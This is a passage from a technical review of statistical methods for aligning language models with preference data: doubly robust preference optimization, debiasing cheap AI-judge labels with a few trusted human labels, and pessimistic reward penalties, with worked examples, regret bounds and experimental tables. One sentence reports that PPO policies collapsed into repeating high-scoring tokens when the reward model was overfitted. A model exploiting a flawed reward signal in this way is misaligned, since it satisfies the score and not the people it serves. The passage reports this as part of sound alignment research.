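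Only variance remains. The table below gives it for the example policy, assuming the developer draws enough responses from that policy to make the direct part exact.

| Method, with a known sampling policy | Variance for one pair | Standard error with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratios alone | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| DRPO with a correct preference model | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| DRPO with a preference model that overrates C | 2.16 | 0.047 |

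DRPO reaches the *semiparametric efficiency bound*, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples, when the preference model is correct. With the faulty model, its variance is almost nine times that of importance ratios alone, because the correction has to undo a large error using a few heavily weighted pairs. Being unbiased means being right on average over many possible datasets, so the estimate from a single dataset can still be wrong. In a dataset of 100 pairs, for example, there is a 13 percent chance that no pair contains C. The estimate is then about 0.65, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

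In many public datasets, the sampling policy is unknown or is a mixture of several models. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating it by fine-tuning a model on the labelled responses. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt the score to a sampling policy that differs from the reference policy. The correction then becomes

½[π(Y₁)π_ref(Y₂) − π(Y₂)π_ref(Y₁)]/[π̂_s(Y₁)π̂_s(Y₂)] · [Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)].

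This reduces to the DRPO correction when the sampling and reference policies are the same. When they differ, each response needs its own probability ratio, and the two ratios are multiplied. If the policy generates one response 5 times as often as the sampling policy does, and the reference policy generates the other response 4 times as often as the sampling policy does, that part of the weight is 5 × 4 = 20. Old preference data from an unrelated model can therefore make the correction very noisy, even if that model's probabilities are known.

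### Is winning the same as earning more reward?

DRPO maximizes win probability, whereas ordinary RLHF maximizes reward. Let h(y) be the probability that response y beats a response from the reference policy. A policy's win probability is then the average of h over its responses, so h plays the role of a reward. The best policy under a KL penalty is therefore proportional to π_ref · exp(h/β), by the derivation in the first section.

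If the Bradley-Terry model holds, h rises with the true reward r, so the same response to each prompt is best under both objectives. Without a penalty, the policy that always gives that response maximizes both. Xu and colleagues use this to turn their guarantee on win probability into a guarantee on reward.

With a penalty, the two optimal policies generally differ because h levels off. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives a response with reward 0, and very rarely gives one of two better responses, with rewards 3 and 6. These win about 95.3 and 99.8 percent of the time. Suppose also that the penalty for each objective is set so that the response with reward 3 gains a factor of 20 over the one with reward 0. The reward objective then favours the response with reward 6 over the one with reward 3 by a further factor of 20, while the win-probability objective favours it by a factor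 of only 1.35. Adjusting β therefore cannot make the two policies agree on all three responses.

Even without a penalty, the objectives can disagree if the policy model is too limited to give the best response to every prompt. Against the same reference policy, a policy that always earns a reward of 1 wins 73 percent of the time. A policy that earns 6 half the time and −1 otherwise wins only 63 percent, even though its average reward is higher, at 2.5. Neither objective is wrong, but the two are not interchangeable for a developer who cares how much better a response is, and not only how often it wins.

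### Regret bounds for DRPO, PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues compare DRPO with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for the second stage of RLHF. Assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds, they bound the difference in true reward between the best policy and the learned one. In the next table, n is the number of labelled pairs, v is a measure of the policy class's complexity similar to the VC dimension, and c is the smallest gap, across all prompts, between the rewards of the best and second-best responses. The reward error is the root-mean-square error of r̂, and the sampling error is the root-mean-square error of π̂_s/π_s, with a slightly stricter definition for DPO.

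| Method | Upper bound on lost reward, up to constants |
|---|---|
| PPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + reward error |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + sampling error |
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + reward error × sampling error |

If both errors are 0.1, they contribute 0.1 to the bounds for PPO and DPO and 0.01 to the bound for DRPO. If the sampling policy is known, the last term disappears for both DRPO and DPO. DRPO's clearest remaining advantage over DPO is then that it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. Xu and colleagues prove a similar bound on lost win probability without assuming that model.

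These bounds measure reward alone, without subtracting the KL penalty, so β itself adds to the bounds for PPO and DRPO, and the reward error enters PPO's bound to first order. Including the penalty would add curvature to the objective, and the plug-in policy would then lose only a second-order amount for errors small compared with β. The comparison therefore doesn't show that PPO has first-order regret on the penalized objective it maximizes.

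They are also upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not prove that a method does better. Xu and colleagues argue that the error terms for PPO and DPO are tight in some settings. But if the policy model could represent every policy and data were unlimited, DPO would converge to π̂_s · exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to 1, regardless of which policy generated the responses. As β shrinks, this policy approaches always choosing the best response, even if π̂_s is wrong. The sampling error in DPO's bound therefore matters mainly when the policy model cannot represent every policy.

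The constants can change the comparison too. Let W be the largest importance ratio for any policy in the class. In the proofs, the last term is multiplied by √W for PPO and by W for DRPO. With W = 100 and both errors at 0.1, PPO's term is 10 × 0.1 = 1 and DRPO's is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so DRPO no longer has an advantage. Unlike PPO's, DRPO's √(v/n) term is also multiplied by W, even when the sampling policy is known.

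For language models, W can be enormous. The best policy for reward alone always gives the best response, so W is at least one divided by that response's probability under the sampling policy. If the response has 200 tokens and the sampling policy gives each a probability of one half, W is at least 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The conversion from win probability to reward adds another factor of about 400 in the worst case if rewards can differ by 6. The product of errors is an advantage when the policy stays close to the sampling policy, but the theorem guarantees little for a policy that moves far from it.

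### From the estimate to a training algorithm

Xu and colleagues made practical changes to train a policy on this objective. For each prompt, they drew two or three new responses from the current policy and raised their probabilities in proportion to the preference model's predicted win rates. They also included every labelled pair in both orders, so that each response could serve as Y₁ in the correction.

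The correction's gradient is the importance ratio times the prediction error times the gradient of log π(Y₁). When an annotator prefers Y₁ and the preference model didn't expect it, the correction raises the probability of Y₁. They clipped the ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5 to limit the variance, which brings back some of the bias. In the example, C's ratio of 23 would become 2.5. They also treated the clipped ratio as a constant when taking the gradient, so that responses outside the limits still affect training. Differentiating through the clipped ratio would give those responses no influence. Without clipping, both methods give the same gradient.

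The KL penalty had a weight of 0.04, but h lies between 0 and 1, so this weight isn't comparable to a β of 0.04 for rewards on a wider scale.

### Testing the estimate with deliberately wrong models

The cleanest test of double robustness evaluates only a fixed policy. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on IMDb film reviews and used it to complete reviews from their first five words. They took the true rewards from a sentiment classifier and used them to generate preference labels. They then trained a second policy with DPO. By generating many responses from both policies, they found that the second beat the first with a probability of 0.681.

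They made the preference model wrong by replacing each predicted win probability with a random number between 0 and 1. For a wrong sampling policy, they used the model from before fine-tuning. The random predictions put the direct estimate near 0.5, so the correction has to add the remaining 0.18.

Over 500 simulations, the estimator had by far the largest error when both models were wrong, and in that case it barely improved beyond 800 pairs. With either model correct, the error was much smaller at moderately large sample sizes, and with both correct it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs. A repeat of the test used a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives root-mean-square errors, calculated from the reported mean squared errors.

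| Models, in the 7-billion-parameter test | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Wrong preference model only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Wrong sampling policy only | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Both wrong | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The second row does not fit the theory well. With a correct sampling policy, the error should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, or by about 18 percent between 2,000 and 3,000 pairs, but it fell by less than 1 percent. An error that stops shrinking suggests a bias, and clipping is a plausible source, since the importance ratios were capped at 100 even in this test. So the larger test supports the claim that one correct model reduces the error, but not that a correct sampling policy is enough to remove it.

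### Training on summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained models on two datasets of real human preferences. In TL;DR, a 1-billion-parameter model summarizes Reddit posts. The reference policy for this task is misspecified because its developers fine-tuned it on a filtered part of the data. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), a 1.5-billion-parameter model answers users' questions. They tried DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model and with a general preference model that can represent cyclic preferences.

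GPT-4o-mini judged both tasks on prompts from the same datasets. On HH, DRPO with the Bradley-Terry model beat PPO in 57 percent of comparisons and was about level with DPO. DRPO with the general preference model did best. PPO was unstable on this dataset. When the reward model was overfitted, the policy collapsed into repeating high-scoring tokens. The PPO baseline therefore used an early version of the reward model, with an accuracy of 72.1 percent, and settings selected to keep training stable.

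DRPO and PPO used the same reward model on HH, so the 57 percent does not come from better preference predictions. But DRPO maximizes win probability while PPO maximizes reward, and they also optimize these objectives differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the correction.

Xu and colleagues also ran a test on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The benchmark normally compares each model's responses with GPT-4-Turbo's, but all the trained models did badly in that comparison, so the researchers used responses from the fine-tuned starting model instead. The next table combines the TL;DR results with the length-adjusted AlpacaEval results from their conference slides, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*. DRPO used the Bradley-Terry preference model for TL;DR and the general preference model for AlpacaEval.

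| Method | DRPO's win rate against it on TL;DR | Its own win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 92.2% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| DRPO | – | 86.4% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| RSO | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 90.0% | 73.6% |

On TL;DR, DRPO beat DPO, PPO, and every DPO variant in the table. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the misspecified reference policy, which should harm DPO more than DRPO. ORPO, the closest competitor, uses no reference policy, which fits that explanation. But contrastive preference optimization doesn't use one either, and it lost 90 percent of its comparisons.

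With unlimited data, IPO maximizes the same target as DRPO, so the choice of target can't explain its 98.5 percent loss rate. The cause might be the missing correction, the lack of new responses during training, or poor tuning, since the DPO variants mostly ran with a software library's default settings.

All the TL;DR win rates are multiples of half a percent, as they would be with 200 comparisons per method. If so, the standard error for ORPO is about 3.5 points, and DRPO's lead over ORPO is barely distinguishable from chance. Its lead over most of the other variants is too large to be due to chance.

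The judge's instructions for TL;DR favoured short summaries, and the models were weak. In one post, pupils spent two weeks looking for a first-year student. The DRPO summary gave the length of the search as four weeks, and the DPO summary as about four years. The judge preferred the DRPO summary for its clarity. That was probably the right choice, but a summary can win such a comparison and still be inaccurate.

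On AlpacaEval, Dr. DPO did clearly better than DRPO, and rDPO did about as well as DRPO. Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO all allow for mislabelled pairs, which earlier work had found in HH. DRPO's preference model did not, and Xu and colleagues expect that a noise-aware one would improve DRPO's results, though they did not test this. Without the length adjustment, DRPO's win rate was 84.8 percent and Dr. DPO's was 90.9 percent. Dr. DPO also scored 90.9 percent in the AlpacaEval test of VRPO, and VRPO scored slightly higher. If the two tests used the same set-up, correcting the loss on the labelled pairs worked better on these prompts than correcting the policy's objective.

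## Can a few trusted labels correct many cheap ones?

The corrections in the previous sections rely on human labels, which are expensive. An AI judge can label far more pairs, but its preferences differ from people's, and a policy trained on its labels learns those differences. A developer can have the judge label every pair and pay people to label a small random sample of them. The developer can then use these *trusted labels* to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. People make mistakes too, but we assume for now that the trusted labels are correct.

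### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method for estimating quantities such as averages. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's answers to the old policy's. An AI judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks the new policy in 62 percent of them. People also label a random 500 of these pairs. On those 500, the judge picks the new policy 61 percent of the time and people pick it 54 percent of the time. The judge therefore picks the new policy about 7 points too often, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55 percent.

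Write Y for a person's label and Ŷ for the judge's label, both 0 or 1. The estimate is

(average of Ŷ over all pairs) + (average of Y − Ŷ over the trusted pairs).

This is the doubly robust score from the hospital example, except that the judge replaces the outcome model and "a person labelled this pair" replaces "this patient received the treatment". The probability of a human label is 500/10,000 = 0.05, so the score counts each prediction error 1/0.05 = 20 times, and averaging over all 10,000 pairs gives the formula above. Because the developer chose the labelling probability, one of the two nuisances is known exactly, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) also connects these methods to the older literature on doubly robust estimation.

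According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the correction requires that the trusted pairs come from the same population as the rest and that the judge was not trained on the trusted labels. In the paper's tests on housing prices, reusing the training data for the correction produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. If the judge has to learn from the trusted labels, a developer can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). This method resembles cross-fitting and makes better use of the labels than setting some aside for training.

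### How much a judge adds

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. Suppose people's labels split evenly between wins and losses, so one trusted label has a variance of 0.25. If the judge disagrees with people on a share d of the pairs, equally often in each direction, the difference Y − Ŷ has a variance of d. With unlimited judge labels, the corrected estimate is therefore less noisy than one from the trusted labels alone only if d is below 0.25.

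*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ that moves the estimate from the trusted labels alone (λ = 0) to the full correction (λ = 1). Every λ gives an unbiased estimate, and the best λ in this example is 1 − 2d. The table shows how many trusted labels a developer would need without a judge to match one trusted label with a judge.

| Judge disagrees with people on | Full correction | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
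| 5% of pairs | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 40% | 0.63 | 1.04 |

When the judge disagrees with 40 percent of the trusted labels, the full correction is worse than ignoring the judge, and even the best weight reduces the number of trusted labels needed by only about 4 percent. High disagreement is hard to avoid with preference data. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, a judge that always picks the majority's choice still disagrees with 30 percent of the individual labels.

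The developer also has to estimate λ. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that estimating λ can make the tuned estimate worse than the trusted labels alone, unless the judge's labels correlate strongly enough with people's, given the number of trusted labels available. With no correlation, the tuned estimate is always worse. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, unbiased correction can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. They measured even smaller savings in practice.

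### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the correction to policy training. For a pair of responses Y₁ and Y₂, let m be the lead in implied reward that the policy gives Y₁, which is β times the difference between the two values of log(π/π_ref). Let Z and Ẑ be the human's and the judge's labels, equal to 1 if Y₁ wins. DPO's loss for the pair is −log σ(m) if Y₁ wins and −log σ(−m) if it loses. These differ by exactly m, so replacing the judge's label with the human's changes the loss by −(Z − Ẑ)·m. The debiased DPO loss is therefore

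(average DPO loss with the judge's labels) − (average of w·(Z − Ẑ)·m over the trusted pairs).

When a person prefers Y₁ and the judge does not, the correction rewards the policy for raising Y₁'s lead.

The weight w is needed because the trusted pairs may come from an older dataset that a different model wrote. It is a density ratio, the probability that the model behind the cheap pairs writes Y₁ and Y₂ divided by the probability that the model behind the trusted pairs does. If both sets come from the same source, w is 1.

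When the developer has to estimate the ratio as ŵ, the loss has a bias of

E[(ŵ − w)·(g̃ − g)·m],

averaged over trusted pairs, where g is the probability that people prefer Y₁ and g̃ is the judge's probability. The bias is again a product of two errors and vanishes if either the ratio or the judge is correct.

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derived the same loss with equal weights for image generators and showed that it is equivalent to training on altered labels. If people label a quarter of the pairs, the correction for each trusted pair counts four times. A pair that the judge labels 0 and a person labels 1 then gets a target of 4, although a win probability cannot exceed 1. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as m grows, so a policy that can memorize the trusted pairs can push the total loss down without limit. Theorems for these methods rule this out by limiting the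 complexity of the policy class. In practice, the developer has to stop training early enough to prevent it.

### Debiased IPO and the regret bounds

Xia and colleagues also debias IPO, which maximizes the probability of beating the reference policy under a KL penalty. They use the previous section's correction for mismatched sampling policies, with the AI judge as the preference model, so the method is closely related to DRPO. Debiased IPO generates new responses throughout training and uses the judge to compare them, while debiased DPO works on a fixed dataset.

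In the next table, N is the number of cheap labels, n is the number of trusted labels, v is the complexity of the policy class, and ν is the rate at which the judge's labels differ from people's. The ratio error is the root-mean-square error of ŵ for DPO, and of the estimated sampling policy for IPO.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Upper bound, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased DPO | Lost reward | (1/β)·[√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × ratio error] |
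| Debiased IPO | Lost win probability | β + √(v/n + v/N) + v/n + v/N + judge error × ratio error |

Only the bound for debiased IPO contains a product of two estimation errors. The last term of the debiased DPO bound looks similar, but its √ν factor tracks how often the judge's labels disagree with people's, not how wrong the judge's probabilities are. If people split evenly on a pair and the judge reproduces that split exactly, their labels still differ half the time. So a ratio error still has a first-order effect on the DPO bound even when the judge's probabilities are perfect. The bias of the loss itself is a product of the two errors, so this weakness seems to come from the proof's use of label disagreements.

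The theorem behind the IPO bound assumes that both errors shrink to zero, but a ready-made judge does not improve as the developer collects more data. A known sampling policy still removes the product of the errors, and the bound then depends mainly on √(v/n), the term for the scarce trusted labels.

In the DPO bound, ν reduces that term. With a judge that disagrees on 4 percent of labels, n trusted labels count as 25n, and at 40 percent disagreement they count as 2.5n.

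### Results with flipped labels

To test the methods, Xia and colleagues took preference datasets, flipped 40 percent of the labels at random to imitate a poor judge, and then restored the true labels for a random 20 percent of the examples. They trained one policy with ordinary DPO on this mixture, in which about a third of the labels were wrong, and another policy on all the true labels.

For IMDb film reviews, a 125-million-parameter model wrote pairs of completions, and GPT-4o-mini's choices served as the true labels. A sentiment classifier compared the final policies with the starting model. The other tasks used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and an AI judge compared its responses with those in the dataset. The last column shows the share of the gap between ordinary DPO and DPO with all true labels that the correction closed.

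| Task | Ordinary DPO | Debiased DPO | All true labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews, flipped labels | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, flipped labels, temperature 0.1 | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Summaries, flipped labels, temperature 1.0 | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% | 111% |
| Dialogue, flipped labels, temperature 0.1 | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, flipped labels, temperature 0.7 | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 102% |
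| Dialogue, weak AI judge, temperature 0.1 | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge, temperature 0.7 | 74.5% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 53% |

Debiased DPO clearly beats training on the mixture. But Xia and colleagues did not train a policy on the trusted fifth alone, and the earlier arithmetic suggests such a policy could have done just as well. At the start of training, when m is zero, the noise in DPO's gradient is proportional to 0.25 for a trusted label and 0.4 for the correction. A judge that randomly flips 40 percent of its labels therefore adds noise and almost no information. The debiased policy may have done well mainly because it gave the trusted labels enough weight.

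The IPO results are consistent with this. A variant that gives the trusted labels extra weight beat debiased IPO in all seven comparisons, for example by 77.6 to 71.7 percent on summaries at temperature 0.1. An uncorrected version of IPO that trains on fixed data beat debiased IPO in four of the seven. Debiased IPO has a better regret bound than debiased DPO, but on IMDb it reached only 87.4 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for debiased DPO. However, it trained for one pass over the data instead of three.

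Pham and colleagues did include the missing baseline. They took 5,000 image pairs, used human labels for 1,250, and had the vision-language model Qwen label the rest. With the larger of their two image generators, training on the human labels alone gave 22.57 on PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference. Adding Qwen's labels without a correction gave 22.61, the debiased loss gave 22.83, and human labels for all 5,000 pairs gave 22.84. On a second dataset, the differences were much smaller, and in one case the uncorrected mixture did slightly better.

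They also tried CLIP, an image-text model that agreed with people on only about half of the pairs, which is no better than guessing. With the larger generator, debiasing CLIP's labels gave 22.57, the same as the human labels alone, as expected from an uninformative judge. With the smaller generator, it gave 21.90, compared with 21.91 for Qwen and 21.76 for the human labels alone. Information from the judge can't explain that gain, so something else about the training must have helped.

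### Do random flips resemble judge bias?

Random flips shrink a preference without reversing it. If a third of the labels are wrong at random, a response that people prefer 90 percent of the time wins 63 percent of the comparisons, and one that everyone prefers wins 67 percent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data still ranks the responses correctly, but it shrinks their reward differences to about a third of the true size or less, and no difference exceeds 0.69. The trained policy then stays closer to the reference policy, much as if the developer had chosen a larger β.

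A smaller β could undo much of that damage without any trusted labels. Xia and colleagues used default settings throughout, so some of debiased DPO's lead may come from stronger optimization. If the developer knows the flip rate, they can also correct the loss directly, as the DPO variant rDPO does in the previous section.

A systematic bias in the judge can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose people prefer a padded answer to a concise one 40 percent of the time, but the judge prefers it 70 percent of the time. Collecting more judge labels only makes the wrong ranking more certain, and a smaller β makes the policy pad more.

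Real judges make errors of this kind. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that answer style affected their verdicts far more than answer order. Three of the five favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined eight judges. The weakest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32 percent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and stronger MiniMax models changed 12 to 15 percent. Replacing a single Qwen3-1.7B vote with the majority of five raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, because the votes tended to share mistakes.

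For the last two rows of the table above, Xia and colleagues used the same Qwen3-1.7B as the weak judge and a 30-billion-parameter model in place of the human annotators. The two models agreed on 62 percent of the pairs, close to the 60 percent that the random flips produced. Yet the correction closed only 53 to 60 percent of the gap, compared with 92 to 102 percent on dialogue with flipped labels. The comparison isn't exact, because the response pairs and the final evaluator also changed, but it suggests that random flips make the method look better than it would with a real judge. In some of the debiased IPO experiments, Qwen3-1.7B both supplied the "human" labels and judged the results.

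The correction doesn't assume that errors are random, which is an advantage over subtracting a suspected bias by formula. Trusted labels can also show whether a judge's preference, such as one for length, is a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed the effect of length from a judge's verdicts on machine-written summaries, which reduced the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. In that dataset, longer summaries really were better, with a correlation of 0.79 between length and human scores.

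However, the trusted pairs must be representative of the pairs the developer trains on. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to casual ones. These errors cancel in a balanced trusted sample, so the judge appears unbiased about length. If the developer then collects mostly coding comparisons, the judge's labels will favour long answers too much. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for developers who select the most informative pairs to label. Its method estimates the reward and the judge's bias together, and favours pairs that help distinguish the two. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, it reduced an estimate of policy regret by 29.1 percent compared with a similar method that ignored the judge's bias when selecting pairs.

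### Accepting some bias

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that strict debiasing is too cautious. At each training step, a developer can compute three average gradients:

- g_T, from the n trusted pairs with their human labels
- g_J, from the same n pairs with the judge's labels
- g_C, from a much larger batch of other pairs with the judge's labels

ABC-Align combines them as

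a·g_T + b·g_C + (1 − a − b)·g_J.

The judge's gradient has a bias of size B, and the combined gradient has a bias of (1 − a)·B for any b. Strict debiasing sets a = 1. The full correction then uses b = 1, while PP-SSL, an earlier training method, adjusts b during training, much like λ in PPI++.

With a = 1, the variance of the gradient can't fall below S/n, where S is the variance left in a trusted label after predicting it from the judge's label on the same pair. More judge labels don't lower this floor, because they carry no information about the remaining variance. Likewise, in Pham and colleagues' experiments with about 1,200 human-labelled pairs, increasing the judge-labelled pairs from 3,000 to 98,000 left their debiased method's score almost unchanged, at 21.91 and 21.89.

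With unlimited cheap labels and the best b, the expected squared error of the gradient is

(1 − a)²·B² + a²·S/n.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a* = B²/(B² + S/n),

and the error at this weight is a*·S/n. With B = 0.05, S = 1 and n = 100, B² is 0.0025 and S/n is 0.01, so a* is 0.2. The squared error falls from 0.01 with strict debiasing to 0.002, of which 0.0016 is squared bias.

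| Bias B | Trusted labels n | a* | Error, strict debiasing | Error, judge only | Error at a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0050 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0090 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

The best mixture never does more than twice as well as the better of the two extremes. Most of the benefit comes from knowing which extreme is better. That depends on B, which the developer must estimate from the same few trusted labels. ABC-Align estimates B by comparing two halves of each trusted batch, and adjusts a and b during training.

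A more serious concern is that noise in the gradient varies between batches and partly averages out over many steps, while bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. The formula can overstate the importance of noise because n counts only the trusted labels in one batch. Setting n to all 3,900 trusted labels instead of a batch of 100 would raise a* from 0.2 to about 0.9.

When *a* is below 1, a share 1 − *a* of the judge's error still has a first-order effect on training, the effect that orthogonality was meant to remove. Frankel and colleagues' convergence guarantee includes the leftover bias, and they also describe a variant that gradually removes it.

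### ABC-Align in experiments

Frankel and colleagues first trained reward models on the Skywork preference dataset, adjusting only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used trusted labels for 1 percent of the pairs and randomly flipped 20 percent of the other labels. ABC-Align ranked 77 percent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70 percent for PP-SSL and 64 percent for a model trained on the trusted labels alone.

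They then replaced the flipped labels with labels from other reward models, and trained policies with DPO on a separate dataset, UltraFeedback. In both tests, they measured accuracy on held-out pairs. For DPO, accuracy is how often the policy's implicit reward ranked the preferred response higher.

| Test | Trusted labels alone | Uncorrected mixture | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 5% trusted, judge agrees on 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
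| Reward model, 5% trusted, judge agrees on 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| Reward model, 5% trusted, judge agrees on 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Reward model, 5% trusted, untrained judge (50%) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |
| DPO, 5% trusted, 10% of other labels flipped | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| DPO, 30% trusted, 10% of other labels flipped | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

ABC-Align leads in every row, but some of the results don't fit its explanation. It did better with the judge that agreed on 74 percent of pairs than with the one that agreed on 82 percent. Labels from an untrained judge also raised accuracy from 66 to 71 percent, even though they contain no information about people's preferences. Mixing them in may have regularized the model, which would help when there are few trusted labels even if the judge were useless.

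Accepting bias may explain only part of ABC-Align's lead over PP-SSL. In a test with 5 percent trusted labels and 10 percent flips, Frankel and colleagues also tried fixed weights. The best unbiased setting reached about 67 percent accuracy, and the best setting that allowed bias (a ≈ 0.2) reached about 69 percent. With automatic tuning, PP-SSL reached only 64 percent and ABC-Align reached 68 percent, so half or more of that gap came from poor tuning of PP-SSL's weight.

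The accuracy measure also favours biased methods when the errors are random flips. Flips shrink reward differences, as in Xia and colleagues' experiments, and this biases the gradient, although Frankel and colleagues describe flipped labels as unbiased. The bias doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't lower accuracy in these tests, but it would matter for a policy trained with a KL penalty.

The last experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores them relative to one another. A program checked the answers to the trusted prompts, and a noisy reward model scored the others. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1 percent of held-out problems with 5 percent of prompts trusted and 75.2 percent with 30 percent trusted, about 1.5 to 2 points more than with PP-SSL.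 In this experiment, the program and the reward model both scored new answers from the current policy, so the correction kept up with the policy as it changed. A program can check new answers at almost no cost, but for open-ended writing, people would have to keep labelling throughout training.

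## Does penalizing uncertain rewards do the same job?

The methods so far use labelled responses to remove the reward model's errors, whereas *pessimism* leaves the errors in place. The developer estimates how uncertain each reward is, subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, and trains the policy on the lower score, so a response with a high but uncertain score loses its advantage. This method needs no importance ratios, but it works only if the estimated uncertainty is large wherever the reward model badly overrates a response.

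### The basic guarantee

Let s(y) be the stated uncertainty of the reward for response y, and let λ be the weight of the penalty. Suppose the true reward lies within λs(y) of the estimate for every response. The penalized reward r̂ − λs is then never above the true reward and never more than 2λs below it. If π̂ maximizes the expected penalized reward and π* is the best policy for the true reward,

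E_π̂[r] ≥ E_π̂[r̂ − λs] ≥ E_π*[r̂ − λs] ≥ E_π*[r] − 2λ·E_π*[s].

The first step holds because the penalized reward is a lower bound, and the second because π̂ maximizes it. The third holds because the bound is at most 2λs too low. Rearranging gives

regret ≤ 2λ·E_π*[s].

The same proof works with a KL penalty if each policy's penalty is subtracted from its terms.

Under the same assumption, the regret of the plug-in policy is at most λ·E_π̂[s] + λ·E_π*[s], where the first term measures uncertainty about the learned policy's responses and the second measures uncertainty about the best policy's responses. Pessimism replaces the first term with another copy of the second, so the bound becomes 2λ·E_π*[s] and no longer depends on uncertainty about responses that only the learned policy would choose.

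Unlike an orthogonal correction, pessimism leaves the bound first-order in s, so halving s only halves the bound. But pessimism requires good coverage only of the best policy, whereas DRPO's bound depends on the largest importance ratio of any policy in the class.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) measures a policy π's coverage by the sum of π(y)²/π_s(y) over all responses, where π_s is the sampling policy. In the three-response example at β = 1, the sum is about 1.2 for the best policy and 100 for a policy that always answers C. A guarantee for plug-in training has to account for the 100, while the pessimistic guarantee depends only on the 1.2.

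With a KL penalty, curvature can still make the regret second-order. The error of the penalized reward, d = r̂ − λs − r, lies between −2λs and 0. As shown earlier, the regret is the average variance of the error along a path from the best policy to the learned one, divided by 2β. Moving along this path shifts probability towards the least underrated responses, where d² is smallest, so the mean of d² never exceeds its value under the best policy. Therefore

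regret ≤ E_π*[d²]/(2β) ≤ 2λ²·E_π*[s²]/β.

This bound needs no coverage factor, unlike the plug-in bound. Barla and colleagues prove a similar result for a pessimistic form of DPO, where the bound is the smaller of a first-order term and a second-order term.

### What the penalty does to response C

The reward model in the example gives C a score of 4, although C's true reward is −2. In the next table, λ is 2, the scores of A and B are treated as certain, and the stated uncertainty of C's score varies. An uncertainty of 1.5 is roughly the standard error that 1,000 comparisons would give.

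| Stated uncertainty of C | Penalized score of C | True reward at β = 1 | True reward at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.10 | −1.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.27 | −1.32 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

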